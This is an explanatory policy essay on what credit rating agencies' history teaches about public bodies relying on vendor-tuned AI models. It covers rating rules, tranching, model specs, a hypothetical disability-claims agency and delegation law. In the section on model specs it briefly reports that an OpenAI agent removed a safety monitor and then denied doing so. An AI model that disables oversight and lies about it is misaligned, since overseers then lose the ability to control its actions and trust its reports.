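# Lessons from credit rating agencies for public dependence on privately tuned AI

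## Background: credit ratings, public rules and privately tuned AI

A credit rating is a private firm's graded opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The grades run from AAA, for the safest debts, down to C or D, for debts in default or close to it. Rating agencies, the firms that issue these opinions, date back to 1909, when John Moody published his first bond ratings in the United States. Moody's, Standard and Poor's, and Fitch dominate the business. At the end of 2025, these three accounted for about 93% of the outstanding ratings reported by the ten agencies registered with US regulators.

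Credit ratings began as advice that investors could ignore. From the 1930s on, US regulators wrote ratings into their rules, so a private agency's rating could determine which bonds a bank was allowed to hold. In 2007 and 2008, a great many of those ratings proved wrong at the same time.

Public bodies have begun to rely on another kind of private judgment, the output of AI models. The company that trains each model decides what it should favor, avoid and refuse. How much public bodies can learn from the history of the rating agencies depends on how similar the two arrangements are.

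### What a rating measures

A lender has two things to worry about: that the borrower will stop paying, and that little will be left to recover afterwards. Standard and Poor's and Fitch mainly grade the chance of default. Moody's grades expected loss, which combines both worries:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the money lost in a default

A bond with a 2% chance of default, where default would cost the holders half their money, has an expected loss of 1%. So does a bond with a 1% chance of default, where default would cost them everything. The two bonds therefore deserve the same grade from Moody's, though the second looks twice as safe on a scale that measures only the chance of default. Moody's acknowledged this trade-off in an earlier guide to its scales. For bonds built out of pools of loans, Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023) also describes a limit on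 how far the final grade may be above the grade that default risk alone would earn, typically three to five steps.

Moody's calls its ratings "forward-looking opinions of the relative credit risks" of debts. An Aaa grade (Moody's spelling of AAA) ranks a bond above one graded Aa, but Moody's does not promise that any fixed share of Aaa bonds will pay in full. The grade also does not cover the risk that a bond's market price will fall or that its holder will be unable to find a buyer. Regulators and investors who treated AAA as a synonym for "safe" assumed more than the agencies had claimed.

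Until the early 1970s, the agencies made their money from investors, who subscribed to their manuals. They then began to charge the issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds. Moody's and Fitch switched at the start of the decade, and Standard and Poor's followed within a few years. Under this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, the seller of a bond chooses and pays the firm that rates it.

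Why rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond sellers is still debated. One explanation is that photocopiers let subscribers share the rating manuals for free, although office copiers had been on sale for a decade by then. Another is the collapse of the Penn Central railroad in 1970. It defaulted on short-term debt that investors had considered safe, which gave other borrowers good reason to pay for ratings that showed they were creditworthy. Rules that favored highly rated bonds gave sellers a further reason to pay. The older model still exists on a small scale, and Moody's *Credit ratings* page lists a rating that the company shows only to investors and lenders who subscribe. Letting sellers choose who rates their bonds creates an obvious conflict of interest, which did most of its damage in a kind of bond that barely existed in 1970.

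### How a pool of risky loans becomes mostly AAA

Suppose a bank buys 1,000 home loans of $200,000 each and sells bonds backed by the $200 million pool. These bonds are called mortgage securities, and the homeowners' monthly payments go to the bondholders. If every bondholder had the same claim, they would share losses equally, and the bonds would be about as risky as the average loan. So the bank divides the claims into layers, called tranches, and fixes the order in which they take losses.

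In this invented pool, the bottom layer is $10 million, the middle layer $30 million and the top layer $160 million. Suppose 8% of the homeowners default, and each default costs half the loan once the lender has sold the house. Eighty defaults at $100,000 each make a loss of $8 million, all of which the bottom layer absorbs. The middle layer loses money only if the pool's losses pass $10 million, and the top layer only if they pass $40 million, which would take more than 400 defaults. Buyers of the bottom layer get a high interest rate for taking the first losses. The top layer, which makes up 80% of the pool, can get an AAA rating, although almost none of the loans would earn that rating on their own.

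The protection is real and involves no fraud, but whether it is enough depends on one assumption about how the homeowners' defaults are related. If they default independently, 400 defaults are practically impossible when the average is 80. But a fall in house prices can affect many homeowners at once. Say there is a one-in-twenty chance that prices fall across the whole country, and that 45% of the homeowners default if this happens and 6% if it does not. The average default rate is still about 8%, but there is a one-in-twenty chance that the pool loses $45 million. In that case the bottom and middle layers are worth nothing and the top layer starts losing money too. An agency that looked only at the average default rate could not distinguish this pool from one in which defaults are independent.

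Banks then bought the middle layers of many mortgage securities, which were hard to sell, pooled them and cut that pool into layers as well, creating a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. The agencies again rated most of it AAA, reasoning that middle layers from different pools would seldom fail together. In the invented example, a middle layer is untouched when its pool loses $10 million and worthless when it loses $40 million, so a national fall in house prices would wipe out every middle layer at once and leave no money to pay the AAA bonds built on them.

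Moody's now adds the mark "(sf)", for structured finance, to its grades on these securities. Moody's says the mark is meant to stop readers from presuming that a layered security and an ordinary company's bond with the same letter grade will behave alike. It still aims for the two to be roughly equivalent over long periods.

The crisis unfolded much as the example suggests. US house prices stopped rising in 2006 and then fell across the country. Many homeowners with weak credit records had borrowed expecting to refinance later, and they defaulted when they could not. The losses wiped out the bottom layers and reached layers that the agencies had rated safe. From the summer of 2007 the agencies downgraded mortgage securities and CDOs in large batches. Banks and funds that held these bonds had to raise capital or sell at about the same time, often because a rule or contract referred to the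 rating. Lenders stopped trusting each other's collateral. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and governments rescued other institutions to stop the collapse from spreading. The US government's commission of inquiry called the three agencies key enablers of the crisis.

### How a vendor tunes a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Its maker first trains it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of raw writing. It can then continue a medical report or a conspiracy theory with equal fluency. Tuning is the further training and instructions the maker uses to shape how the model behaves. The vendor is the company that tunes the model and supplies it to a public body. The model's objectives are what it has been shaped to favor, avoid or refuse.

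Tuning consists mainly of training on judgments. The vendor usually collects several answers from the model to the same question and hires people to judge which are better, following guidelines the vendor has written. It trains a second model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the language model over many rounds so that its answers score higher with the second model. The language model ends up with habits that nobody wrote down individually, such as how much it hedges, whose account it credits and when it declines to answer.

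An AI can also judge a model's answers. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, uses a method called Constitutional AI. Fortune (2026) described the model as critiquing and revising its own answers during training using written principles, so that human feedback is no longer the only guide. The results therefore depend heavily on the principles and on whoever selects them. Anthropic's 2023 list drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Neither was an odd choice for a consumer product, but no legislature helped choose the mix. In January 2026 the company replaced the list with a longer document on what Claude is, how it should behave and which values it should have.

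Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish descriptions of how their models should behave, and that little independent guidance exists for writing them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized the Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people to make their own choices, and taking care over the people the work affects. OpenAI treats the first as the foundation for the rest. Microsoft had published its own rulebook in September, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

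OpenAI explained the revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. As models take more consequential actions, the company wrote, they must go beyond interpreting specific instructions and use judgment where those instructions give no guidance. That is probably the right direction for a capable model, but it also makes tuning matter more for public use, because the more a model fills in for itself, the more the result depends on how the vendor trained it. The change may be smaller than it sounds, though. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one philosophically and practically similar to the old.

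A published document is better evidence of what the vendor intends than of what the model does. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explained that it usually writes the Spec to run up to three months ahead of the models, and gave several reasons why they fall short of it. Training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can never cover every situation that arises in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. OpenAI tests for these gaps with a public set of scenarios and reports that compliance has improved over time, but gaps remain. A week before the October revision, as Constantin noted, the company disclosed that one of its agents (a model that carries out tasks by itself) had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

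The last parts of tuning are instructions that reach the model as text while it works. Some come from the vendor and some from the customer, and they can conflict, so the vendor trains the model to rank them. The October 2025 edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out this ranking, which it calls the "chain of command". Rules at the "root" level come only from OpenAI, and no message can override them. Next come "system" rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or type of user. These are followed by instructions from the "developer", OpenAI's word for a customer who builds an application on the model, and then by requests from the application's "user". OpenAI's defaults apply to anything these instructions leave open.

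| Layer | Who sets it | What a customer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human or AI judgments | Vendor | Choose another vendor |
| Firm rules in the published document | Vendor | Read them |
| Standing instructions sent with each conversation | Vendor | Possibly not even see them |
| Settings for the customer's own application | Customer | Write them, within the vendor's rules |
| Defaults | Vendor | Override them |

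The October 2026 edition of the Model Spec keeps this division of power. By the company's own account in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains the models; developers direct their applications within those boundaries; and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers.

Customers do control much of how a model behaves. OpenAI's stated policy is to keep the firm rules few and to let customers change as much as possible. A public body that wants a particular format, a sober tone or the exact wording of a statute can ask for it, and in most cases its instruction will override the vendor's default.

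It can see much less of the layers above. OpenAI warned in the 2025 edition that developers "may not be aware of the existence or contents of the system messages", and that they may not receive the hidden reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI committed to being open with ChatGPT users about the important rules behind the model's behavior, but it only encourages customers who build their own applications on the model to do the same. A member of the public who deals with a government office through such an application therefore depends on that office to explain the rules, and the office may not know all of them.

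### The comparison and where it strains

A hypothetical state agency decides 100,000 disability claims a year. An examiner now reads each file, which holds medical records, a work history and the claimant's statement, and decides whether the claimant meets the state's legal test for disability. The agency plans to have a vendor's model read every file and draft a recommended decision, which an examiner will approve or change. The agency writes the instructions for its application, which cover the text of the legal test, the layout of the draft and what to disregard. The vendor controls the model's training, firm rules and standing instructions. If the vendor's choices lead to the wrong decision on one claim in a hundred, 1,000 people a year will be affected.

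Suppose two doctors disagree about how far a claimant can walk, and the agency's instructions do not cover the point. The model will still produce a draft, and which doctor it favors will depend on tendencies the model acquired in the vendor's training. The vendor probably did not have such cases in mind during that training.

Before 2008, public bodies relied on judgments about bonds that they could not easily check, made by firms they did not control. The disability agency is about to rely in the same way on an AI's judgments about claimants. If the arrangement itself did the harm in 2008, then the same harm can follow from AI, and safeguards that would have helped with ratings should help here too. Nearly all of this argument depends on that condition. Someone could object that the damage came from features peculiar to mortgage bonds, such as short loan histories and a housing boom, which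 have no equivalent in a disability office. The objection has some force, so the comparison has to be justified separately for each safeguard.

There is some reason to think that a vendor's aims can differ from a public body's. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec opens with three goals, one of which is to protect OpenAI "from legal and reputational harm". The company has since explained that these goals are not direct instructions to the model but should help settle ambiguous cases. Concern for its reputation will often make a vendor better. But how a decision reflects on the software supplier has no bearing on whether a person is legally entitled to a disability benefit, and examiners are there mostly to decide ambiguous cases.

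The two arrangements differ in at least three ways, and these do not all point in the same direction.

Credit ratings can be checked against events, because after enough years anyone with the records can count how many bonds of each grade defaulted. For mortgage securities, that evidence came far too late to help. Many AI judgments can never be checked this way. No later event shows whether a claimant was disabled within the meaning of the statute, since a person who goes back to work after a refusal may have recovered or may have run out of money. Appeals give the agency some evidence, but only about the people who appeal, and each appeal decision is itself another judgment. OpenAI makes a related point about its own work: mathematics has objective standards of success, whereas models often operate where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". Some public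 tasks, such as picking tax returns for audit, do have outcomes to check against, which makes them more like ratings. For disability claims, the agency is in a worse position than a bond regulator in 2006, because the regulator could eventually have checked the ratings against defaults.

Payment also differs, in a way that seems to favor the disability agency. The regulators who relied on credit ratings were not the rating agencies' customers and had little bargaining power. The state often pays for its AI model, so it can set contract terms, test the model before signing, and buy from another vendor. In that respect the disability agency resembles the investors who bought Moody's manuals before the 1970s. The comparison is imperfect because the claimants, who have the most at stake in the judgment, neither choose the vendor nor pay it, while the agency that does both has a budget to protect.

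The remaining difference is breadth of use. A rating agency's method for mortgage securities did one job, whereas the model that drafts disability decisions may also write software, tutor schoolchildren and answer questions about recipes. Its vendor tunes it for all of those uses. OpenAI, for example, justifies its firm rules by citing the "broad spectrum of developers and users" it expects to serve. A revision meant to please people chatting on their phones can therefore change how the next version of the model reads a medical file. A state disability agency is a small customer, so its needs are unlikely to shape the chat product. Any tendency that does harm in the agency's claims office may also be present in every other office that bought the same model, whatever the task there.

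## Finding where a private judgment decides a public matter

A public body can find out where it depends on a private firm by changing only the firm's opinion and keeping the facts of a case the same. If this changes someone's legal position, for example because a bank may no longer buy a bond or a claimant no longer gets a payment, the opinion is deciding a public matter. The opinion is still advice if nothing changes until an official has reached a conclusion from the facts.

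Applying this test to credit ratings would have taken a long time. In *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy* (2009), the law professor told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that there were so many rating-based rules "that it is hard even to count or find them". US regulators had added the rules one at a time over seventy years, usually to solve some smaller problem, and nobody had planned for there to be so many.

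### How ratings entered the rules

The first formal rule dates from 1931, when many banks held bonds that had fallen below their purchase price. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises national banks, let them keep bonds rated BBB or better on their books at the purchase price, but required them to write off part of the value of lower-rated bonds. Two bonds bought for $1,000 and trading at $700 could have different values in the same bank's accounts purely because of their ratings.

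In 1936 the Comptroller went further and barred banks from buying bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". The main text of the regulation named no rating agency. An asterisk led to a note telling banks that they would find these terms in "recognized rating manuals", and that in doubtful cases they needed the support of two. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 listed bonds failed the test, according to Partnoy's 1999 article *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*

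The Missouri Bankers Association complained that the Comptroller had delegated the judgment of what makes a sound investment to private agencies. Later the same month the Comptroller, J.F.T. O'Connor, told California bankers that there was no intention to "delegate this responsibility to the rating services", and that bank directors remained responsible for what they bought. O'Connor may well have meant it, but the market behaved as though he had delegated the judgment. Within a few years, a writer on bond ratings observed that dealers could almost never sell a bank a bond rated below BBB. Companies also began to seek ratings before they sold their bonds, whereas the agencies had previously rated bonds already on the market.

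This dependence predates the rules. Before 1930, courts had begun to treat ratings as evidence that a trustee had invested prudently, and regulators then added a penalty for ignoring the ratings.

Insurance came next, in 1951, according to *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2009). That year the association of state insurance regulators set up an office to sort insurers' bonds into six classes, largely by credit rating. The classes came to determine how much capital an insurer needed, meaning money of its own to absorb losses. In the late 1990s the requirement was 0.3% of the value of most bonds rated A or better, 1% for BBB, 2% for BB and 30% for a bond in default.

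In 1975 the SEC wrote credit ratings into its net capital rule, which limits how much a brokerage firm can owe relative to its own capital. When a firm calculates its capital, it must discount the bonds it holds by an amount called a haircut. The change allowed smaller haircuts on some bonds if the agencies rated them highly.

In 1984, Congress provided in the Secondary Mortgage Market Enhancement Act that a bond could count as a "mortgage related security" only if at least one recognized agency had put it in one of its top two grades. Bonds that qualified were exempt from various state restrictions. From 1991, the SEC let money market funds, which many people use much like bank accounts, keep no more than 5% of their assets in short-term company debt rated below the top grade.

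| Year | Rule | What the rating decided | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Comptroller's ruling on bond values | Whether a bank could keep a bond on its books at cost | Capital charge |
| 1936 | Comptroller's ruling on purchases | Whether a bank could buy the bond | Limit on holdings |
| 1951 | State insurance regulators' bond classes | How much capital an insurer came to need | Capital charge |
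| 1975 | SEC net capital rule | How much of a bond's value a brokerage firm could count | Capital charge |
| 1984 | Mortgage securities statute | Whether a bond met the legal definition | Statutory definition |
| 1991 | SEC limits on money market funds | How much of an issuer's debt a fund could hold | Limit on holdings |
| 2001 | Bank capital rule | How much capital a bank needed for layered securities | Capital charge |

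The 1931 ruling belongs with the capital charges because a write-off comes out of the bank's capital. A capital charge makes a low-rated bond more expensive to own, but a buyer who wants it enough can still pay, whereas a limit on holdings keeps the buyer out. Definitions are the hardest to trace because they take effect wherever another law uses the defined term, and whoever wrote that law may not have been thinking about ratings. For example, the SEC's rule for money market funds defined a recognized agency by cross-reference to the 1975 capital rule.

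A word search alone cannot find every dependence on a private judgment. A search of the 1936 regulation for "Moody's" would have found nothing. Private documents matter too, because by 2009 loan contracts and investment guidelines had copied regulators in relying on ratings, and a downgrade could trigger a sale or a demand for cash that no public rule required.

### Why the SEC chose "nationally recognized" agencies

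The 1975 rule also accepted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO, and dozens of later rules used the same label. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on the SEC's own archives, traces how the phrase entered the rule.

Brokerage firms had been failing in large numbers since the late 1960s while holding customers' money, and the SEC wanted a single capital rule for all of them. Its draft at the end of 1972 did not mention rating agencies. The SEC received 151 comment letters, of which 13 discussed the agencies and nine recommended using their ratings. The National Association of Securities Dealers proposed "any nationally known statistical service which is recognized by the SEC", which was close to wording the New York Stock Exchange had long used for its own members.

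Some of the SEC's staff disliked the idea. One official said that the responsible division preferred market prices to ratings for certain short-term debt. The SEC had just investigated the Penn Central default and found that a rating service had kept the railroad's debt in the "prime" category until three weeks before the bankruptcy, even though the service knew of the railroad's troubles. In September 1973 the official leading the work said the staff were still uncertain about ratings. Two months later the SEC proposed using them anyway, with the new label.

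A Chicago securities firm asked the SEC to name the rating agencies it had in mind. The final rule of June 1975 required ratings from two of them but named none. The SEC identified Moody's, Standard and Poor's, and Fitch only in March 1976, in a letter to Lehman Brothers.

The letters suggest that the SEC introduced the label because it needed a way to grade bonds that took little staff time, and that it copied a method the stock exchange and the bank regulators already used. The Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies* gives a popular alternative explanation, that the SEC feared a bogus agency would sell AAA grades to anyone who paid. That fear would have been reasonable, but the archival history notes that the economist who proposed this explanation had not used archives or interviews. The historians also suspect that the SEC liked a vague label because it preserved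 the agency's discretion, though this is harder to prove.

Hardly anyone noticed when the SEC began requiring brokerage firms to use the rating agencies' ratings. In June 1976, soon after the change, a congressional committee questioned the heads of the agencies about why they had rated New York City's debt highly until shortly before its fiscal crisis. Nobody at the hearings mentioned the new requirement. The SEC did not publish its criteria for which agencies qualified until a 2006 law forced it to.

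### What a grade was worth to a bank

The bank capital rule of 2001 put an unusually clear price on a private opinion. It covered mortgage securities and other bonds made from pools of loans, and left ordinary company bonds alone. The Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001) sets out a percentage called a risk weight for each rating, and the capital a bank needed followed from it:

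capital required = amount held × risk weight × 8%

| Rating of a $100 million holding | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB | 100% | $8 million |
| BB | 200% | $16 million |

A bank with $8 million of capital to spare could hold $100 million of BBB securities or $500 million of AAA ones. If an agency downgraded a BBB holding to BB, the bank needed twice as much capital against it, even if nobody had missed a payment. The table did not cover securities rated below BB, which were treated more harshly. A bank that kept the unrated bottom layer of its own pool had to hold a dollar of capital for every dollar it kept.

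The rule rewarded banks for turning loans into rated bonds. Ordinary home loans had a risk weight of 50%, so $160 million of them required $6.4 million of capital. The AAA top layer of the invented pool described earlier was also $160 million, but it required only $2.56 million. A bank could sell its loans into such a pool, let other investors take the lower layers, buy back the top one and need 60% less capital per dollar held. Some reduction was fair, because the lower layers absorb losses first, but regulators let the rating agencies judge whether those layers were thick enough.

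The Mercatus Center also published an analysis of bank holding companies, the parent firms of banks, which compared those whose subsidiaries had sent regulators comments on the rule with those whose subsidiaries had not. On average, only the companies whose subsidiaries had commented took advantage of the rule. Highly rated securities of the kind it favored stayed at about 1% of the other group's holdings. This is a correlation, and the banks that commented were probably already dealing in these securities, but it does suggest that the rule's favorable treatment influenced the firms that had noticed it.

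Some commenters had warned the regulators that ratings were never meant to set capital requirements, and that the sellers of the bonds were paying for them. The regulators answered that investors' reliance on ratings disciplined the agencies, so it was reasonable for regulators to rely on them too. But many investors relied on ratings because regulators required them to, so investors and regulators were each counting on the other to check the ratings.

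As a safeguard, each regulator could still change a risk weight case by case, according to the FDIC's *Final Rule to Amend the Regulatory Capital Treatment of Recourse Arrangements* (2001), a letter to the heads of the banks. To use that power well, a regulator would have had to study the individual security, which was the work that ratings were supposed to make unnecessary.

### The regulatory license

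Partnoy calls what the agencies were selling a "regulatory license." A good rating entitles the seller and buyers of a bond to better treatment under the rules, just as a driver's license entitles someone to use the road. People will pay for that entitlement whether or not the rating is informative.

Partnoy illustrates the idea with a private company, Upton Sinclair, Inc., that grades meat. Shoppers pay attention to its grades only while they are accurate. Then the government rules that people may buy only Grade A meat, as certified by a few approved graders, including Upton. Upton can now charge more, because sellers need an approved grader's stamp to have any customers. It also has less reason to be careful, because its business now depends on keeping its approval, and the government may be slower than shoppers to notice more fat in the sausages. Partnoy meant the argument to cover any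 field in which a regulator writes the grades of a fixed set of private graders into law. A state that required its offices to use one of three approved AI models would be granting the same kind of license.

Limits the SEC set in 1991 allowed money market funds to keep at most 5% of their assets in debt with second-tier ratings. Two Federal Reserve economists, Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post, found that the extra interest paid by companies with these ratings rose from 0.21 to 0.47 percentage points between June 1990 and February 1991, as the limits approached. A recession and several defaults happened around the same time, so the limits cannot explain the whole increase. More strikingly, the funds held only about 0.01% of their assets in this debt by the end of 1991. Bad publicity probably frightened them as well, but either way they made almost no use of the discretion they had.

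Kisgen and Strahan found a cleaner test. In February 2003 the SEC unexpectedly recognized a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service of Toronto, which gave legal force to ratings that had only been advice in January. The two economists took 90 bonds from 42 companies that Dominion had already rated and compared Dominion's January ratings with the average from Moody's and Standard and Poor's. They then followed the bonds' yields, the return that investors demanded, until December. Because they used the January ratings throughout, no new opinion from Dominion could explain a change in yields.

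When Dominion rated a bond above the other agencies' average, each notch of difference (one step on the scale, such as BBB to BBB+) lowered the yield by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt. When Dominion's rating was worse, yields did not move. This asymmetry suggests that the rules affected yields, rather than the SEC's approval simply making investors trust Dominion more. Greater trust should also have raised yields on the bonds Dominion rated lower, but the rules often used a bond's best or second-best rating, so an extra low one did little harm.

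The effect was largest, at about 54 basis points, for bonds near the line between BBB and BB, where the rules changed most sharply. Only nine companies in that group had a better rating from Dominion, so the figure is rough. Most companies Dominion rated were Canadian. After Kisgen and Strahan adjusted for this and for changes in credit quality, the effect near that line remained, but the effect on other bonds was no longer statistically significant. They found no effect when they repeated the test with false dates in 2004 and 2005.

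This is good evidence that licenses existed and had a price, but not that ratings were worthless as information, which is closer to what Partnoy claimed in 1999. Yields moved when Moody's split its grades into finer steps in 1982, with no change in the rules, so the finer grades must have given investors new information. Hill (2005), in *Regulating the Rating Agencies*, thought the system needed improving rather than rescuing, and cited Standard and Poor's figures showing that 0.52% of AAA debt, 19.52% of BB and 54.38% of CCC defaulted over 15 years. The grades were clearly informative for the kinds of debt the agencies knew well. The license was dangerous because it was worth just as much on new kinds of debt that the agencies didn't know well.

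### Grading what a model does

The test from the start of this section also applies to AI. The question is whether changing the model's output, while keeping the file the same, changes anyone's legal position. How easily it does depends mostly on what officials do with the output.

| Grade | What the model does | When it decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writes up a decision that an official has already made | When the official signs reasons that were not the real ones |
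| Ranking | Sorts cases or flags some for attention | When staff never reach the bottom of the list |
| Default recommendation | Proposes an outcome that stands unless staff change it | When staff rarely change it |
| Automatic decision | Issues the outcome | Always |

A rating in one of John Moody's early manuals was advice and less intrusive than anything in this table. The 2001 capital rule worked like a default recommendation: the rating set the capital charge unless a regulator stepped in. The 1936 ban came close to an automatic decision, whatever the Comptroller intended.

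Automatic decision is the easiest grade to spot and can cause serious errors. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system find people guilty of fraud without human review. The state later rechecked about 22,000 of these findings and judged 93% of them wrong. Ranking attracts less attention, but a tax office that can audit only 500 returns and works down a ranked list of 10,000 is in effect using the ranking to decide whom to audit.

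Official inventories are a reasonable place to start. US federal agencies publish lists of their AI uses, and the combined list for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries. Agencies had to mark uses that affected people's rights or safety, but did not have to report how often staff departed from the output. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to take special care where an AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Whether the output is a principal basis is the right question, but answering it requires evidence of how staff use the output, which an official filling in a form before launch does not have.

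From 2014, Polish job centers used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. The program was officially advisory, and clerks could change the category, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. In practice, the program made the decision for almost everyone.

Staff who rarely depart from a model's recommendations may be deferring to it, or they may agree with it because it is right. There is also evidence that people can resist a bad recommendation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child-welfare screening tool to display some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues reported in 2020 that call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. The workers had spoken to the caller and could see the family's records, so they had other information to compare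 with the score.

Both systems were much simpler than a language model, so they are an imperfect guide. A score comes without reasons, whereas a language model's draft includes reasons and quotations from the file. These may help an examiner who has read the medical records find mistakes, but an examiner who has read only the draft will probably find it convincing.

Workload can limit how many drafts an examiner changes, whatever the examiner thinks of them. Suppose an examiner must decide 20 claims in an eight-hour day. Approving a draft takes 10 minutes, but changing one takes two hours because the examiner must reread the file and write new reasons. Approving all 20 drafts would take 200 minutes, leaving 280. Each change adds 110 minutes, so the examiner has time for only two a day. An examiner who meets the target can therefore change at most 10% of drafts, and if the model is wrong in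 15% of claims, at least a third of its errors will get through.

### The disability agency's plan

The agency's plan is a default recommendation, because the model will propose an outcome before any examiner has reached one. The agency calls the model's output a draft, which makes the plan sound like the lowest grade in the table.

The plan also contains smaller judgments that the agency should list separately. The model chooses which medical records to mention, and an examiner short of time will see only those. When two doctors disagree, it chooses which one to rely on. It also writes the reasons, which an appeal judge may later read as the examiner's own. An examiner who agrees with the outcome can still miss a poor choice in any of these judgments.

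Other offices also use the agency's decisions. If the state offers property tax relief and reduced bus fares to anyone the agency has found disabled, the model's draft affects those programs too, although neither has bought any AI. This works like the 1984 definition of a mortgage security. The agency will find these uses only by searching other offices' rules for references to its own decisions.

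To learn whether the recommendation is really advisory, the agency could run a trial before launch. The model drafts decisions for 2,000 randomly chosen files. Examiners decide 1,000 of them without seeing the draft and the other 1,000 with it, under the normal workload. Suppose examiners who don't see the draft reach a different outcome from it in 12% of claims, while those who see it change it in only 2%. Showing the draft would then have changed the outcome in at least 10% of claims, or for about 10,000 people a year. Allowing for chance in samples of this size, the true figure is probably between 8,000 and 12,000.

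Some of those changes will be improvements, because examiners make mistakes that the model may catch. The trial measures only how much the model influences decisions. To learn whether it improves them, the agency would need a panel of senior examiners to review the disputed files without knowing which answer came from the model.

With results like these, the agency should record the plan as a default recommendation that settles about a tenth of claims by itself, and apply its safeguards on that basis. It should also repeat the trial whenever the vendor updates the model or managers raise the daily target, because either change could bring the plan closer to automatic decision-making even if the written procedure stays the same.

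## Checking whether the law allows the delegation

Once the disability agency knows that the model's drafts will determine the outcome of about a tenth of its claims, its lawyers have to check whether a public body may let a private firm's product do that. In the United States, they would probably start with the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars the government from giving a private party public power without supervising it. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in two cases about coal and has since made it fairly easy to satisfy.

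### The federal test

In 1935 Congress passed a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners agree on wages and hours that would bind every other producer, so a small company's competitors could set its labor costs. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the power went to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the firms they would regulate.

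Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices but gave a federal commission the power to approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The boards were as self-interested as before, but a public body now made the final decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, government may still use private helpers only if they work under an agency that has authority over them and monitors their work.

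The modern version of the test comes from the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecom carriers pay for the fund, contributing $8.4 billion in 2024. Each carrier owes a percentage of its revenue, which the FCC resets every quarter. For that calculation, a private nonprofit company adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts, estimates what the subsidies will cost, and sends both figures to the FCC at least a month before the quarter starts. The FCC can revise them before it announces the percentage. If it makes no further change within 14 days, the percentage counts as approved under its rules.

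The challengers argued that the private company was really setting the charge and that the FCC was a rubber stamp. The Court disagreed by six votes to three because the FCC relied on the company "only for non-binding advice", according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. Anyone unhappy with an action by the company can ask the FCC to decide the matter afresh. The company may not make policy, and it must ask the FCC what to do when the rules do not cover a situation.

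As for rubber-stamping, the Court said it was enough that the company's figures have no force until the FCC gives its "say-so, regardless of how freely given". The last five words matter most to an official who plans to use AI. Taken at face value, they mean that an agency that approves everything has the same constitutional position as one that rejects half of what it receives.

### Approval before the fact and review after it

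The test is harder to apply when the private body acts first and the agency reviews the result later. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about this in lawsuits over the regulation of horse racing.

In 2020 Congress recognized a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, as the body that would write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which mainly protects consumers, oversees it. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the Authority's power to write rules because the FTC could check only whether a proposed rule was consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, for example, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's view. Within six weeks of the ruling, Congress gave the FTC power to rewrite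 the rules, and the Fifth Circuit and another appeals court now accept the rule-writing arrangement.

They still disagree about enforcement. Judge Duncan (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, held that review after the fact comes too late. The Authority can investigate an owner, search a barn and impose a fine without asking the FTC, and the penalty applies immediately unless the FTC or one of its judges suspends it. In one case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had forgotten in a trailer. The Authority fined the vet $5,000 and imposed a 14-month ban from practice, and the FTC declined to review the decision. In another, a person facing a $55,000 fine and a four-year ban settled, so the FTC never ruled on the penalty. The Authority's website listed more than 3,300 rulings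 by June 2026. Duncan compared the arrangement to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, where the police would not be enforcing the speed limit if they only heard the appeals.

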